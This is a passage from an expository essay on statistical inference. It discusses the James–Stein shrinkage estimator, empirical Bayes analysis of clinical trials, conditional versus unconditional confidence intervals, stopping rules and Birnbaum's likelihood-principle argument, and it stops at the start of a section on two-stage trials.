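where ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. The rule multiplies every measurement by the same factor, which pulls them all towards zero. To pull them towards their own average instead, as in the baseball example, we measure everything from that average and replace d − 2 with d − 3, which requires at least four means.

If we multiply every measurement by a fixed number c, the variance adds c²d to the risk and the squared bias adds (1−c)²‖θ‖². Lowering c from 1 to 0.99 removes about 2 per cent of the variance and adds only 0.0001 × ‖θ‖² in squared bias. For any θ, a small enough amount of shrinkage therefore lowers the risk, and the best c is 1 − d/(‖θ‖² + d). We don't know ‖θ‖², but because of measurement error ‖y‖² averages ‖θ‖² + d, so we can use it to estimate roughly how much to shrink. With one or two means, ‖y‖² varies too much for this to work, but with three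 or more it is reliable enough.

The proof uses a fact now known as Stein's lemma. For a smooth function g, the average of (yᵢ − θᵢ)g(y) equals the average of the derivative of g with respect to yᵢ. The James–Stein estimate misses the truth by (y − θ) − (d−2)y/‖y‖². Squaring this and averaging gives three terms:

d − 2(d−2) E[(y−θ)·y/‖y‖²] + (d−2)² E[1/‖y‖²].

The derivatives of yᵢ/‖y‖² add up to (d−2)/‖y‖², so by the lemma the middle term is −2(d−2)² E[1/‖y‖²]. The risk is therefore

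d − (d−2)² E[1/‖y‖²],

which is less than d at every θ when d is at least 3. If all the true means are zero, the average of 1/‖y‖² is 1/(d−2) and the risk is exactly 2. With ten means, that is 2 against 10 for the raw measurements. The advantage fades as the means move away from zero. Efron and Morris give an upper limit for the risk, which comes to 6.4 if each of the ten means is one standard error from zero and 9.94 if each is ten standard errors away.

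When ‖y‖² is less than d − 2, the James–Stein shrinkage factor is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. Replacing a negative factor with zero lowers the risk further, so the estimator is itself inadmissible.

### Estimating the prior

Bayesian reasoning leads to the same formula. Suppose the true means come from a normal prior with mean zero and variance A. The posterior mean of each θᵢ is then

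(1 − 1/(1+A)) yᵢ.

If we don't know A, we can estimate it from the measurements, because each has mean zero and variance 1 + A (A from the prior and 1 from the measurement error). Under this model, (d−2)/‖y‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1+A). Substituting it for 1/(1+A) in the posterior mean gives the James–Stein estimator. This is *empirical Bayes*, Robbins's approach that Neyman admired, with a normal prior.

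Estimating A adds little error. With ten means and a true A of 1, the average total squared error, or risk, is 10 for the raw measurements, 5 for a Bayesian who knows A and 6 for James–Stein. Estimating A also protects against a bad prior. An analyst who assumed that A was 1 would halve every measurement, and if all ten means were 5, the risk would be 65, while the risk of James–Stein would still be below 10.

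The estimated prior for the baseball players' batting averages has a standard deviation of roughly 0.034, about half the standard error of a single measurement. Their averages over the rest of the season had a standard deviation of 0.037.

When measurements differ in precision, empirical Bayes shrinks the less precise ones more. Efron and Morris applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29 per cent more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Its estimate shrank to 3.5 per cent above expectation, and it dropped to twelfth place. The city with the second-highest raw rate was 21 per cent above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points. Its estimate shrank only to 19 per cent, which put it first.

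### Whose victory?

The guarantee is frequentist because it concerns average loss over repeated samples. It holds at every value of θ and doesn't assume that batting ability follows a normal distribution. The estimator has a Bayesian form, though, and the prior explains when the gain will be large, which the guarantee does not.

Stein's theorem was also awkward for some Bayesians. Under a flat prior for all d means, the posterior means are the raw measurements, which are inadmissible. With ten means, doubling the distance from zero multiplies the prior weight within that distance by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so this seemingly neutral prior puts almost all its weight on enormous means. Efron points out in *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists* that a normal prior with a flat prior on its variance A does much better, and yields an estimator that resembles James–Stein and also dominates the raw measurements.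 He calls the casual use of seemingly uninformative priors "a dangerous practice in high dimensions".

In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, the philosophers Vassend, Sober and Fitelson see a deeper conflict with Bayesianism. If a Bayesian believes that several quantities are unrelated, the expected total loss is a sum with a separate term for each quantity. Pooling the estimates therefore has no benefit, even if the goal is to minimise the total. Yet Stein's theorem seems to imply that the Bayesian should pool them anyway.

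Stein's theorem is a problem for Bayesians only if they use a flat prior, and no one who has thought about batting averages would hold one. A Bayesian who gives each quantity its own proper normal prior, however wide, has an admissible estimator, so no pooling rule dominates it.

Some frequentists reject the result too. Vassend and colleagues cite Aris Spanos, who argues that estimation aims to pinpoint the true value and that using a biased estimator abandons this aim from the start. They reply that no estimator can be relied on to pinpoint the truth with finite data, so preferring a smaller expected error is reasonable. The baseball data support them. Munson's average over 45 times at bat was an unbiased estimate, but it was too low because those times at bat happened to go badly.

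### The total, the pool and the target

Stein's theorem guarantees a smaller total error but not a smaller error for each player. Efron and Morris warn that the risk for a single mean can rise to about d/4 times that of the raw measurement, where d is the number of means. For the 18 players, the worst case is 4.6 times. Better estimates for the other 17 players don't help a club decide what to pay Clemente.

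Efron and Morris's remedy is to cap how far any estimate can move. A cap of 0.68 standard errors cuts the worst-case risk to 1.5 times that of the raw averages and keeps 80 per cent of the expected reduction in risk. Clemente's estimate becomes 0.351, close to the 0.346 he actually hit, but Munson's drops back to 0.218. The cap is a blunt way to allow for exceptional players. Clemente's earlier seasons had already shown that he was one, and a Bayesian could have used them to give him a higher prior mean.

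Another complaint is that the theorem allows us to pool unrelated quantities. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example that pools the share of foreign cars in Chicago with the 18 batting averages. The theorem still holds, but an ill-matched addition can remove most of the gain. Suppose nine true means are zero and a tenth is 20 standard errors away. Pooling all ten gives a risk of about 9.8, while shrinking the nine together and leaving the tenth alone gives 2 + 1 = 3. Adding up squared errors for cars and hits also makes sense only if someone cares about the total.

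Unequal precision can remove the guarantee. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) cites a result by Bock that one version of the estimator dominates the raw values if their variances add up to more than twice the largest variance. With equal variances, this is the usual requirement of at least three means, but one very noisy measurement among several precise ones can violate it.

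We also choose the target, and the theorem holds even for a silly one. Vassend and colleagues note that we could record Clemente's failures instead of his hits while leaving the other 17 players as they were. His failure rate of 0.600 would then shrink towards a group average of about 0.28, which would raise his estimated batting average from 0.400 to more than 0.500. The expected total error would still be lower than for the raw figures, but the gain would be smaller because Clemente would be so far from the others. Choosing a sensible target requires knowledge of the subject, just as choosing a sensible prior does. Vassend and colleagues cite the statisticians Perlman and Chaudhuri, who would not shrink at all without such knowledge. That is too strict if total error is what matters, but it is good advice for anyone who hopes for a large gain.

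### Two senses of "unbiased"

The raw batting averages are unbiased, but they were poor predictions. As with the tanks, zero bias means only that measurements of a given true value average to that value. A manager in April knows the measurement and wants the true value, so the useful property is the reverse, that the true values behind a given measurement average to that measurement.

The raw averages don't have this property. Five of the 18 players were each batting 0.222 after 45 times at bat, and over the rest of the season those five averaged 0.263. Their James–Stein estimate was 0.254.

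A thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree has the opposite pattern. When the temperature is 20.4 degrees, it always shows 20, so it is biased in the usual sense. But if all temperatures between 19.5 and 20.5 are equally common, the true temperatures that produce a reading of 20 average 20.

Vassend and colleagues explain Stein's result with the same distinction. On a plot of true values against measurements, the line that best predicts the measurement from the truth differs from the line that best predicts the truth from the measurement. The raw estimates follow the first line. Shrinkage estimators are designed to approximate the second, which is flatter when the true values lie close together.

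The difference matters most when we pick out the best performers. The six players with the highest early averages had a mean of 0.348. All six did worse afterwards, with a mean of 0.281, close to the 0.280 mean of their James–Stein estimates. Each early average is the player's true average plus an error. These errors average zero across all players, but the players at the top are there partly because their errors were positive. If ten players were equally good, the highest of their raw averages would be 1.54 standard errors too high on average. If each had a true average of 0.265 and 45 times at bat, we would expect the highest raw average to be about 0.366.

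A posterior mean avoids this problem if the prior is right, because it is already the average true value among players with that measurement. Choosing players by their measurements then introduces no further error. If the prior is wrong, this no longer holds, but a frequentist can use new data. An average from the rest of the season is unbiased even for players chosen because of their first 45 times at bat. When true values vary far more than the errors do, selection does little harm and the estimates need little shrinking.

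### Twenty thousand clinical trials

Selection also happens in medical research, because significant results get most of the attention. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences using the main results of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of evidence on medical treatments.

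They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value, which is the true effect in standard errors plus a normal error with variance 1. They described the spread of the z-values with a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, then subtracted 1 from the variance of each distribution to estimate how true effects vary across trials. The baseball analysis used a single normal distribution to describe how the players' true averages vary.

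True effects were small compared with the errors. Investigators usually plan a trial to have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they hope. Given the true effects, the median chance was only 13 per cent.

When a trial's p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, the trial has a 50 per cent chance of overstating the effect by at least 56 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance of overstating it by at least 181 per cent. An identical second trial would have only a 37 per cent chance of reaching significance in the same direction, but the direction of the effect is right 95 per cent of the time.

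Confidence intervals have the same problem. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect in an estimated 97 per cent of trials without a significant result and 89 per cent of trials with one. Since 71 per cent of the trials were not significant, the overall coverage was about 95 per cent. But if a doctor reads only about significant results, the intervals she sees contain the true effect about 89 per cent of the time.

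Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, had already suggested using the distribution of true effects as a prior for new trials. A barely significant estimate (z = 1.96) then shrinks to about 63 per cent of its raw size. They called the method a "frequentist-Bayesian hybrid" and expected objections from both schools, because neither has to accept that a new trial is like a random draw from the database.

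Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, tested a similar estimator on a simulated copy of 18,368 trials, in which they knew the true effects. Shrinkage reduced the root mean squared error from 0.38 to 0.29, as much as adding about 70 per cent more patients would. Among significant trials, the average overstatement fell from 0.21 to almost nothing. The raw estimate did better in trials grouped by large true effects, but the shrunken estimate did better in every group when they sorted the trials by estimated effect.

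The simulation favoured shrinkage somewhat, since the simulated effects and the prior came from nearly the same fitted distribution. In a check that compared real trials with other trials of the same treatment, the gain in estimating a treatment's average effect was slightly larger than in the simulation. The method also assumes that the published estimates are unbiased. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) re-examined the Cochrane z-values and found them consistent with some publication bias, but not much.

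The estimate depends heavily on which past trials are used to form the prior. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) used only 178 phase 3 trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. Treatments that reach phase 3 tend to have larger effects relative to the standard error, so a just-significant estimate shrinks to 87 per cent of its size, compared with 63 per cent under the prior from the whole database. The narrower prior is more relevant to a new phase 3 trial, but it is based on 178 trials instead of more than 20,000.

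## Locating an object from two observations

Statisticians needed more than 20,000 Cochrane trials to work out that 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect less often when the result was significant. In a problem of a kind that the statistician B. L. Welch discussed in 1939, two readings can show that a valid 50 per cent interval is certain to contain the true value, or that it is very unlikely to.

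An object lies at an unknown position θ, and each of two independent readings is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of it. The interval between the readings is a 50 per cent confidence interval for θ because, wherever the object is, the interval contains it in half of all samples. Each reading has an even chance of falling to the left of the object, so both fall to the left in a quarter of samples and both to the right in another quarter. In the remaining half, they fall on opposite sides and the interval contains the object.

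Suppose the readings are 0.1 and 0.9. The object is within half a unit of both, so it must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the interval between the readings is certain to contain it. If the readings are instead 0.49 and 0.51, the object could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The likelihood is the same at every point in that range, so under a flat prior the probability that the object lies between the readings is 0.02/0.98, or about 2 per cent.

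In a quarter of samples, the readings are at least half a unit apart and the interval is always right. In the other three quarters, it is right one time in three. The overall success rate is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so the 50 per cent figure is correct for the rule as a whole, but not for either of the two samples above.

### Four rules for a lost submarine

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) retells the problem as a rescue. A ten-metre submersible has lost contact with its ship, and two bubbles have risen from random points along its length. The rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch, which is halfway along the submersible. Four statisticians on the ship each propose a 50 per cent interval for the hatch's position. The table gives their intervals, with the submersible's length as one unit. Each percentage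 is the share of samples, among those with the same distance between bubbles, in which the interval contains the hatch.

| Rule | Readings 0.49 and 0.51 | Readings 0.1 and 0.9 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the readings | 0.49 to 0.51 (2%) | 0.1 to 0.9 (100%) | 0.33 |
| Midpoint ± 0.146 | 0.354 to 0.646 (30%) | 0.354 to 0.646 (100%) | 0.29 |
| Most powerful | 0.49 to 0.51 (2%) | 0.4 to 0.6 (100%) | 0.25 |
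| Middle half of the possible positions | 0.255 to 0.745 (50%) | 0.45 to 0.55 (50%) | 0.33 |

The second rule comes from the distribution of the midpoint over all samples, and it gives an interval of the same length whatever the readings are. The third starts with the interval between the readings and cuts off any impossible positions. It is the "most powerful" of the four, meaning that it includes false positions least often. The fourth is a Bayesian credible interval under a flat prior.

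All four intervals have the same centre, so the rescuers would drop the line in the same place whichever they used. The choice would matter if they could wait for a third bubble, because they would want to know how uncertain the position was. The most powerful rule is useless for measuring that uncertainty. It gives the interval 0.49 to 0.51 both for readings of 0.49 and 0.51 and for readings of 0.01 and 0.99, although only the second pair locates the hatch almost exactly.

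Morey and colleagues also show that treating 50 per cent as the probability that each interval contains the hatch leads to a contradiction. For readings of 0.49 and 0.51, the intervals are nested. If the narrowest and widest each had a 50 per cent probability of containing the hatch, the hatch would have zero probability of lying inside the widest but outside the narrowest, although that region includes nearly half of the possible positions. Neyman used nested intervals to make the same point and, as described earlier, never offered a probability for a single interval.

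Researchers supply one anyway. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports that this misreading was common in every population studied, including people with long experience. Discussing one such survey, Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents might have had a correct interpretation in mind. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied that this suggestion runs into the *reference class problem*, because one interval belongs to many long-run series, each with its own success rate. For example, the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 belongs both to the series of all pairs of readings, with a rate of 50 per cent, and to the series of pairs 0.02 apart, with a rate of 2 per cent.

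The problem also affects Student's t formula, the standard method for estimating a mean when the spread of the data is unknown. For two measurements, its 50 per cent interval is also the interval between them. Wider t intervals contain the true value more often than narrower ones. Morey and colleagues imagine a supervisor and a student who split 50 participants at random into two halves and get intervals of 53 ± 4 and 52 ± 2 respectively. The student wants to give the narrower result more weight. But that interval is narrow largely by chance, and the average for all 50 participants, 52.5, weights the halves equally.

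### Conditioning on the distance

A frequentist can fix the submarine problem without a prior by *conditioning* on the distance d between the two readings, which means calculating coverage only over samples with the same d. If the object moves, both readings move with it and d stays the same, so d has the same distribution wherever the object is. On its own, d therefore carries no information about the position. Fisher called such a quantity *ancillary*. But d does show how precise the sample is, because readings d apart leave a range of possible positions 1 − d wide.

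Among those samples, the midpoint of the readings is equally likely to fall anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of the object. A frequentist can then keep the interval between the readings and report a confidence of d/(1 − d) if d is below one half and 100 per cent otherwise, or fix the confidence at 50 per cent and report the middle half of the object's possible positions.

Bayarri and Berger give an example of the first approach. Each of two observations is either θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal probability. If they differ, we estimate θ by their average, and if they agree, we subtract one from their shared value. This rule is right 75 per cent of the time overall, but it is always right when the observations differ and right half the time when they agree. Reporting these separate rates still gives an average of 75 per cent, so Bayarri and Berger call conditional measures "fully frequentist" and think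 most people would find them clearly better.

With two readings, the conditional answers equal the flat-prior answers in every sample because, once we know the distance between the readings, the gap between midpoint and object has the same distribution whether we fix the object or the midpoint. *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference* (Fraser, 2004) shows that the answers agree for any number of measurements whose errors have a known distribution that does not depend on θ. Morey and colleagues recommend replacing confidence intervals with credible ones, but the submarine example alone does not require that, because a frequentist who conditions on the distance reports the same interval as their Bayesian. The example does rule out using unconditional coverage to describe a single sample.

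### Cox's two instruments

Cox (1958) gave the best-known argument for conditioning in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. We pick one of two instruments at random, with equal chances, and use it to measure θ once. Both instruments have normally distributed errors, but one is far less precise, and we know which one we used. In Fraser's version, the standard deviations are 100 and 1.

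| 95 per cent rule | Imprecise instrument | Precise instrument | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ± 196 (95% coverage) | ± 1.96 (95% coverage) | 198 |
| Shorter on average | ± 164 (90% coverage) | ± 5 (almost 100% coverage) | 169 |

The second rule is right 95 per cent of the time overall, and its intervals are 15 per cent shorter on average. It makes the long intervals shorter and the short ones longer. Fraser imagines a consultant who advertises the shortest 95 per cent intervals but achieves them by giving clients with bad instruments less than 95 per cent coverage, which those clients could fairly complain about.

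Cox made the argument with a test of whether θ is zero. A conditional test with a 5 per cent error rate rejects zero if the measurement is more than 1.64 standard deviations above it, whichever instrument we used. The most powerful test changes this limit to about 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise instrument and 5 for the precise one. If θ is 100, the precise instrument detects it almost every time under either test, but the imprecise one detects it 39 per cent of the time under the most powerful test and 26 per cent under the conditional test. Overall, the most powerful test has 69 per cent power, compared with 63 per cent for the conditional test.

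Cox accepted that the second test is appropriate if the aim is a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that those properties were sensible to ask for. But if the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", he thought the test "surely no good". If we measured with the bad instrument, it is irrelevant that we might have used a better one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends frequentist methods, agrees. In *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017), she compares a scale that is always right with one that is right half the time. If we choose between them by chance, three quarters of the readings will be right, but this figure hardly matters once we know which scale we used.

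Conditioning has larger drawbacks in the submarine problem. The conditional interval has an average length of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the most powerful rule, and it includes a false position a quarter of a unit from the hatch in 33 per cent of samples, compared with 25 per cent for that rule. If the only aim is to minimise average length, Fraser's formulas lead to a stranger rule, with an average length of 0.24. Its interval includes every possible position when the readings are more than 0.29 apart, so it is certain to be right, and is empty when they are closer together, so it is certain to be wrong. Each case occurs half the time, so this is a valid 50 per cent rule.

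Welch argued against conditioning in this kind of example because it sacrifices power. According to Fraser, Welch and Cox disagreed because Welch wanted good decisions over many uses, while Cox wanted to draw conclusions from one set of data. A laboratory that screens thousands of samples and cares only about its total number of errors could reasonably side with Welch, but the rescuers could not, because they have only one submarine to find.

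### What to condition on

In the submarine and two-instrument examples, the right quantity to condition on is obvious, but there is no general method for finding it. When one ancillary quantity contains all the information in another, *Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026) suggests conditioning on the more detailed one. Often, though, neither contains all the information in the other.

Suppose we want to estimate the correlation between the heights of fathers and sons, and we know the average and spread for each generation from national records. The fathers' heights alone carry no information about the correlation, so they are ancillary, and so are the sons'. We measure ten pairs and express each height in standard deviations from its generation's average. By chance, the fathers' heights vary more than expected and the sons' less, so their squares add up to 20 and 5 instead of the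 expected 10 each. If the correlation is close to zero, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.22 when we condition on the fathers' heights and about 0.45 when we condition on the sons'. We can't condition on both, because that would fix all the data and leave no randomness for calculating coverage.

*Ancillarity* points out another difficulty, with randomised designs. If we choose people for a survey by lottery, the result of the lottery is ancillary, but conditioning on it removes the randomness that many survey methods rely on. Other problems have no exact ancillary quantity. Fraser argues that large-sample theory supplies approximate ones for a wide range of models.

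A comment on Mayo's post quotes the statistician Erich Lehmann, who called the "lack of clear principles" for choosing a frame of reference a fundamental gap in the theory. He thought the choice would always depend partly on context. Bayesians avoid this choice by conditioning on all the data, but they have to choose a prior.

### What a credible interval guarantees

A 95 per cent credible interval has 95 per cent coverage on average over its prior. To prove this, draw θ from the prior, draw the data from the model, and calculate the probability that the interval contains θ in two ways:

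- For any data, the posterior probability that the interval contains θ is 0.95, so the overall probability is 0.95.
- For any θ, the probability that the interval contains it is the coverage at θ, so the overall probability is the prior average of the coverage.

The two must be equal. The credible interval's guarantee therefore holds for every sample, but only on average over positions. A confidence interval is instead guaranteed on average over samples, whatever the position. The flat-prior interval for the submarine has both guarantees. With an informative prior, a Bayesian usually has to give up the one that holds at every position.

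Suppose that instead of the bubbles, the rescuers have a sonar reading with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 kilometre. Their prior for the submarine's position is also normal, with the same standard deviation, and is centred on the planned location. Their 95 per cent credible interval is 2.8 kilometres long, compared with 3.9 for the confidence interval.

| Submarine's distance from its planned location | Coverage of the credible interval |
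|---|---|
| 0 km | 99% |
| 1 km | 96% |
| 2 km | 78% |
| 3 km | 41% |

If submarines drift as the prior assumes, drifts of 3 kilometres are very rare, and the rescuers get shorter intervals that contain the true location 95 per cent of the time. If drifts instead have a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, only 78 per cent of the intervals will contain it. The rescuers could not detect that the prior was wrong from a single reading unless it was very far from the planned location.

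*Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* suggests asking whether it is more interesting to consider new parameters that happen to produce the same data or new measurements of the same parameter. Neither repetition will happen in a single rescue. The first is closer to what the rescuers want to know, but only if they can say how likely a submarine is to be at each location before they make any observations.

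### An argument about the guarantee

The LessWrong post *Bayesian Flame*, by cousin_it, presents coverage as the great advantage of frequentist methods. It says that a frequentist can estimate 100 unrelated quantities from 100 data sets and be right about 90 of them in the long run, whatever the true values, and that no known Bayesian method can reliably do the same. The post also quotes a dialogue by the statistician Larry Wasserman, in which a researcher complains that only 3 per cent of thousands of 95 per cent intervals contained the true value. The Bayesian who recommended the intervals replies, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage".

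One commenter objected that coverage is a frequentist standard and asked where Bayesians fail "by Bayesian lights". This defence is too easy, because Bayesians also need their stated probabilities to be accurate in repeated use.

Another commenter proposed an example in which Bayesian limits fail. An analyst measures many unrelated positive quantities once each, with a standard error of 1, and uses a flat prior over the positive numbers. The example works for lower limits, because the analyst can be sure in advance that, over many quantities, fewer than 90 per cent of the 90 per cent lower limits will be right. Such a limit is below a true value of 1 in 89 per cent of samples, and below a true value of 0.1 in only 33 per cent. The commenter mistakenly made the claim about upper limits, stating that they would exceed the true values less than 90 per cent of the time, whatever those values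 were. The upper limits have more than 90 per cent coverage everywhere, and if a true value is close to zero, nearly all of them are above it.

The reply was that a Bayesian whose prior matches the distribution of the true values must be well calibrated, so a mismatch explains any failure ("Sure looks QED-ish to me"). The proof above shows that this is correct for a proper prior, since coverage below 90 per cent at some values must be balanced by higher coverage at others. The flat prior over all positive numbers is improper, so the proof does not apply and coverage can be too low everywhere. The first commenter agreed that it was fair to demand a proper prior, but asked where it would come from, since nothing guarantees that an analyst's prior matches the true values. In the comments, cousin_it conceded that Bayesian results are at least as good as any frequentist ones if the prior is well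 calibrated.

Someone then proposed a bet in which a Bayesian would make many predictions and accept or refuse odds on their own calibration. A volunteer expected to do badly and would not bet at ordinary odds on quantities the opponent had constructed. That was wise, because an opponent who chooses the true values can pick those where a credible interval has its worst coverage. A confidence interval keeps its coverage even then. But the post's guarantee is only about coverage. Someone who used the interval between two readings to locate 100 objects would be right for roughly 50 of them, and could tell from the distances between readings that about 25 of the intervals were certain to be right.

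## The same data under two stopping rules

In the submarine example, conditioning on the distance between the readings reconciled the two schools. They are harder to reconcile when two experimenters collect the same data but planned to stop under different rules. Suppose each runs independent trials with the same unknown chance of success θ, and each gets three successes in 12 trials, with the third success on the last trial. One had planned to run 12 trials, and the other to stop at the third success.

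| Answer | 12 trials planned | Stop at the third success |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 3/12 = 0.25 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Posterior mean, flat prior | 4/14 = 0.29 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 3.5/13 = 0.27 | 3/12.5 = 0.24 |
| One-sided upper 95% confidence limit | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The unbiased estimates come from the method that gave 74 tanks. A crude unbiased rule estimates θ as 1 if the first trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. Averaging its estimates over every possible order of the results gives the chance that the first trial was a success. With 12 planned trials, the three successes could fall anywhere, so the chance is 3/12. Under the other plan, the twelfth trial had to be a success and the other two successes could fall anywhere in the first 11, so the chance is 2/11. The raw proportion is too high on average under this plan,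 0.32 if θ is 0.25, because the experimenter always ends on a success.

Requiring an unbiased estimate of the probability of success gives absurd answers if the experimenter stops at the first success. *Schools of thought for statistical inference* shows that the only unbiased estimate is then 1 if the first trial succeeds and 0 otherwise. An experimenter whose first success comes on the tenth trial would have to estimate the probability as 0, despite having just observed a success.

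The two rows that agree depend only on the shape of the likelihood, which is the same under both plans. Three successes in 12 planned trials have probability 220θ³(1−θ)⁹, because there are 220 ways to place them. Under the other plan, the probability is 55θ³(1−θ)⁹. The two curves differ only by a factor of four, so they peak at the same value of θ, and the factor cancels when Bayes' theorem rescales the posterior.

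The Jeffreys prior makes the Bayesian result depend on the plan again, because the prior is based on how much information the experiment is expected to provide. The first experimenter runs 12 trials whatever θ is, but the second runs 3/θ on average, which is more when successes are rare. The second experimenter's prior therefore has an extra factor of 1/√θ, which favours small values. This is odd if a prior is supposed to describe what we know about θ. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, quotes Bayesians who accept that they "have to live with" such effects. She also quotes James Berger's defence that a prior can be objective only relative to the goal of the analysis.

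### The likelihood principle

According to the *likelihood principle*, if two results have proportional likelihoods for the same parameter, we should draw the same conclusions about it from both, even if they come from different experiments. Maximum likelihood estimates, and Bayesian estimates with a fixed prior, satisfy this principle. Bias, coverage and p-values do not, because they depend on results that might have occurred but didn't.

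The principle makes most stopping rules irrelevant. The University of Bath's *Principles for Statistical Inference* proves this by writing out the probability of a whole sequence of results. Each decision to continue or stop contributes a factor that depends on the results so far but not on θ, so these factors only rescale the likelihood. In an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu, someone tosses a coin and gets T, H, T, T, H, H, T, H, H, H. They might have planned to stop after ten tosses, at six heads, at three heads in a row, or when heads led tails by two. All four plans would have ended at the same toss, and under the principle the results support the same conclusions about the coin whichever plan was used.

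Savage first heard this idea from the statistician George Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalously wrong. Ten years later Savage said, "I can scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right."

### Birnbaum's argument and the reply

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that two milder principles, which many frequentists accept, together imply the likelihood principle. The first is *conditionality*, the lesson of Cox's two instruments. If a coin toss decides which experiment to run, the result is the same evidence as if that experiment had been chosen without a toss. The second is *sufficiency*, which holds that two results of one experiment are the same evidence if they give the same value of a sufficient summary. The argument applies to the 12 trials as follows.

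1. Imagine that a fair coin decided which of the two plans to use. The two results then have probabilities 110θ³(1−θ)⁹ and 27.5θ³(1−θ)⁹.
2. If we know only that one of them occurred, the chance that it came from the first plan is 80 per cent, whatever θ is. Knowing which plan it was therefore tells us nothing more about θ, and by sufficiency the two results are the same evidence within the coin-toss experiment.
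3. By conditionality, each result is the same evidence with or without the coin toss. The two original results are therefore the same evidence.

Savage called the paper "a landmark in statistics" (*Birthday of Allan Birnbaum*, 2020). But Birnbaum later called its conclusion a "monster", because likelihoods alone give no control over how often we reach wrong conclusions.

Mayo objects that steps 2 and 3 need incompatible calculations. In a test of whether θ is one half or lower, the p-value is 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second. In the coin-toss experiment, with the plan left out of the record, Mayo would average the two and give both results 0.053. Conditionality rules out that averaging and restores 0.073 and 0.033. Mayo concludes that a frequentist can accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle, since the equality in step 2 holds only for a calculation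 that step 3 rules out.

Gandenberger (2015) answers an earlier draft of this objection in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*. Birnbaum's premises specify which results are equal evidence, but not how to calculate. These claims of equality conflict only if we add that evidence depends on the probabilities of results that did not occur, which is the point in dispute. Philip Dawid, in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), also replies that Mayo's conditionality principle is not Birnbaum's. A second discussion with the same title (2014) accepts Mayo's reasoning, but adds that for Bayesians with proper priors a form of the likelihood principle follows from conditional probability anyway.

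Gandenberger and Dawid have the stronger logical argument. A frequentist who reports 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan, is consistent but has rejected one of the premises, because the two results are equivalent under Birnbaum's sufficiency principle. The statistician John Kalbfleisch proposed rejecting a premise openly, by not applying sufficiency to experiments that begin with a random choice between designs. Gandenberger's new proof avoids this restriction by linking both results to the same imaginary experiment, which has only two outcomes, one of them with a likelihood proportional to theirs.

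Even so, the proof does not require anyone to give up frequentist methods. According to Gandenberger, it shows only that those methods do not track evidence in Birnbaum's sense, and a frequentist may care more about how often a method goes wrong. The Bath notes argue that clients should prefer a statistician who focuses on their problem over one who protects a career-long error rate. That is good advice for most clients, but a drug regulator judges hundreds of trials and has its own reasons to limit errors.

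### Private intentions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Beautiful Probability* (2008) uses an example from Jaynes to argue that stopping rules should not affect what we infer from data. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to treat 100, while the other had staked a reputation on the treatment and planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60 per cent. Yudkowsky finds it absurd that the evidence should depend on "the researcher's private thoughts", since the patients would have responded the same way whatever the researcher was thinking.

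This argument is persuasive about the 100 patients, but a stopping rule need not be private. A trial protocol can state it in advance, and it determines which data the researcher could have collected. One reader of the essay also pointed out that researchers who never reach their target may never publish, so there may be many unpublished failures for each published success. Bayesians should allow for that too, because the chance that a result is published then depends on how well the treatment works.

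Frequentists have a more troubling example, which Mayo takes from earlier work. An experimenter takes normal readings with variance 1 and stops as soon as their average is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Even if θ is exactly zero, this is certain to happen eventually. When it does, both the usual 95 per cent confidence interval and the credible interval under a flat prior exclude zero, so the experimenter can guarantee a false conclusion. Cox thought this example was enough to refute the likelihood principle.

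A Bayesian whose prior gives zero a positive probability avoids this problem. Suppose the prior gives zero a probability of one half and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the experimenter stops after 169 readings, with the average just at the limit of 0.15, the probability that θ is zero rises from 50 to 66 per cent, because that average fits zero poorly but fits most of the alternatives even worse. If θ really is zero, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls to 5 per cent is at most 1 in 19, however long the experimenter continues. This guarantee depends on the prior, and a flat prior does not provide a similar one.

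### The bias in a two-stage trial

Early stopping also distorts estimates. Suppose a researcher takes one reading x₁ from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. If x₁ exceeds a threshold c, she stops and reports x₁. Otherwise she takes a second reading x₂ and reports the average of the two.

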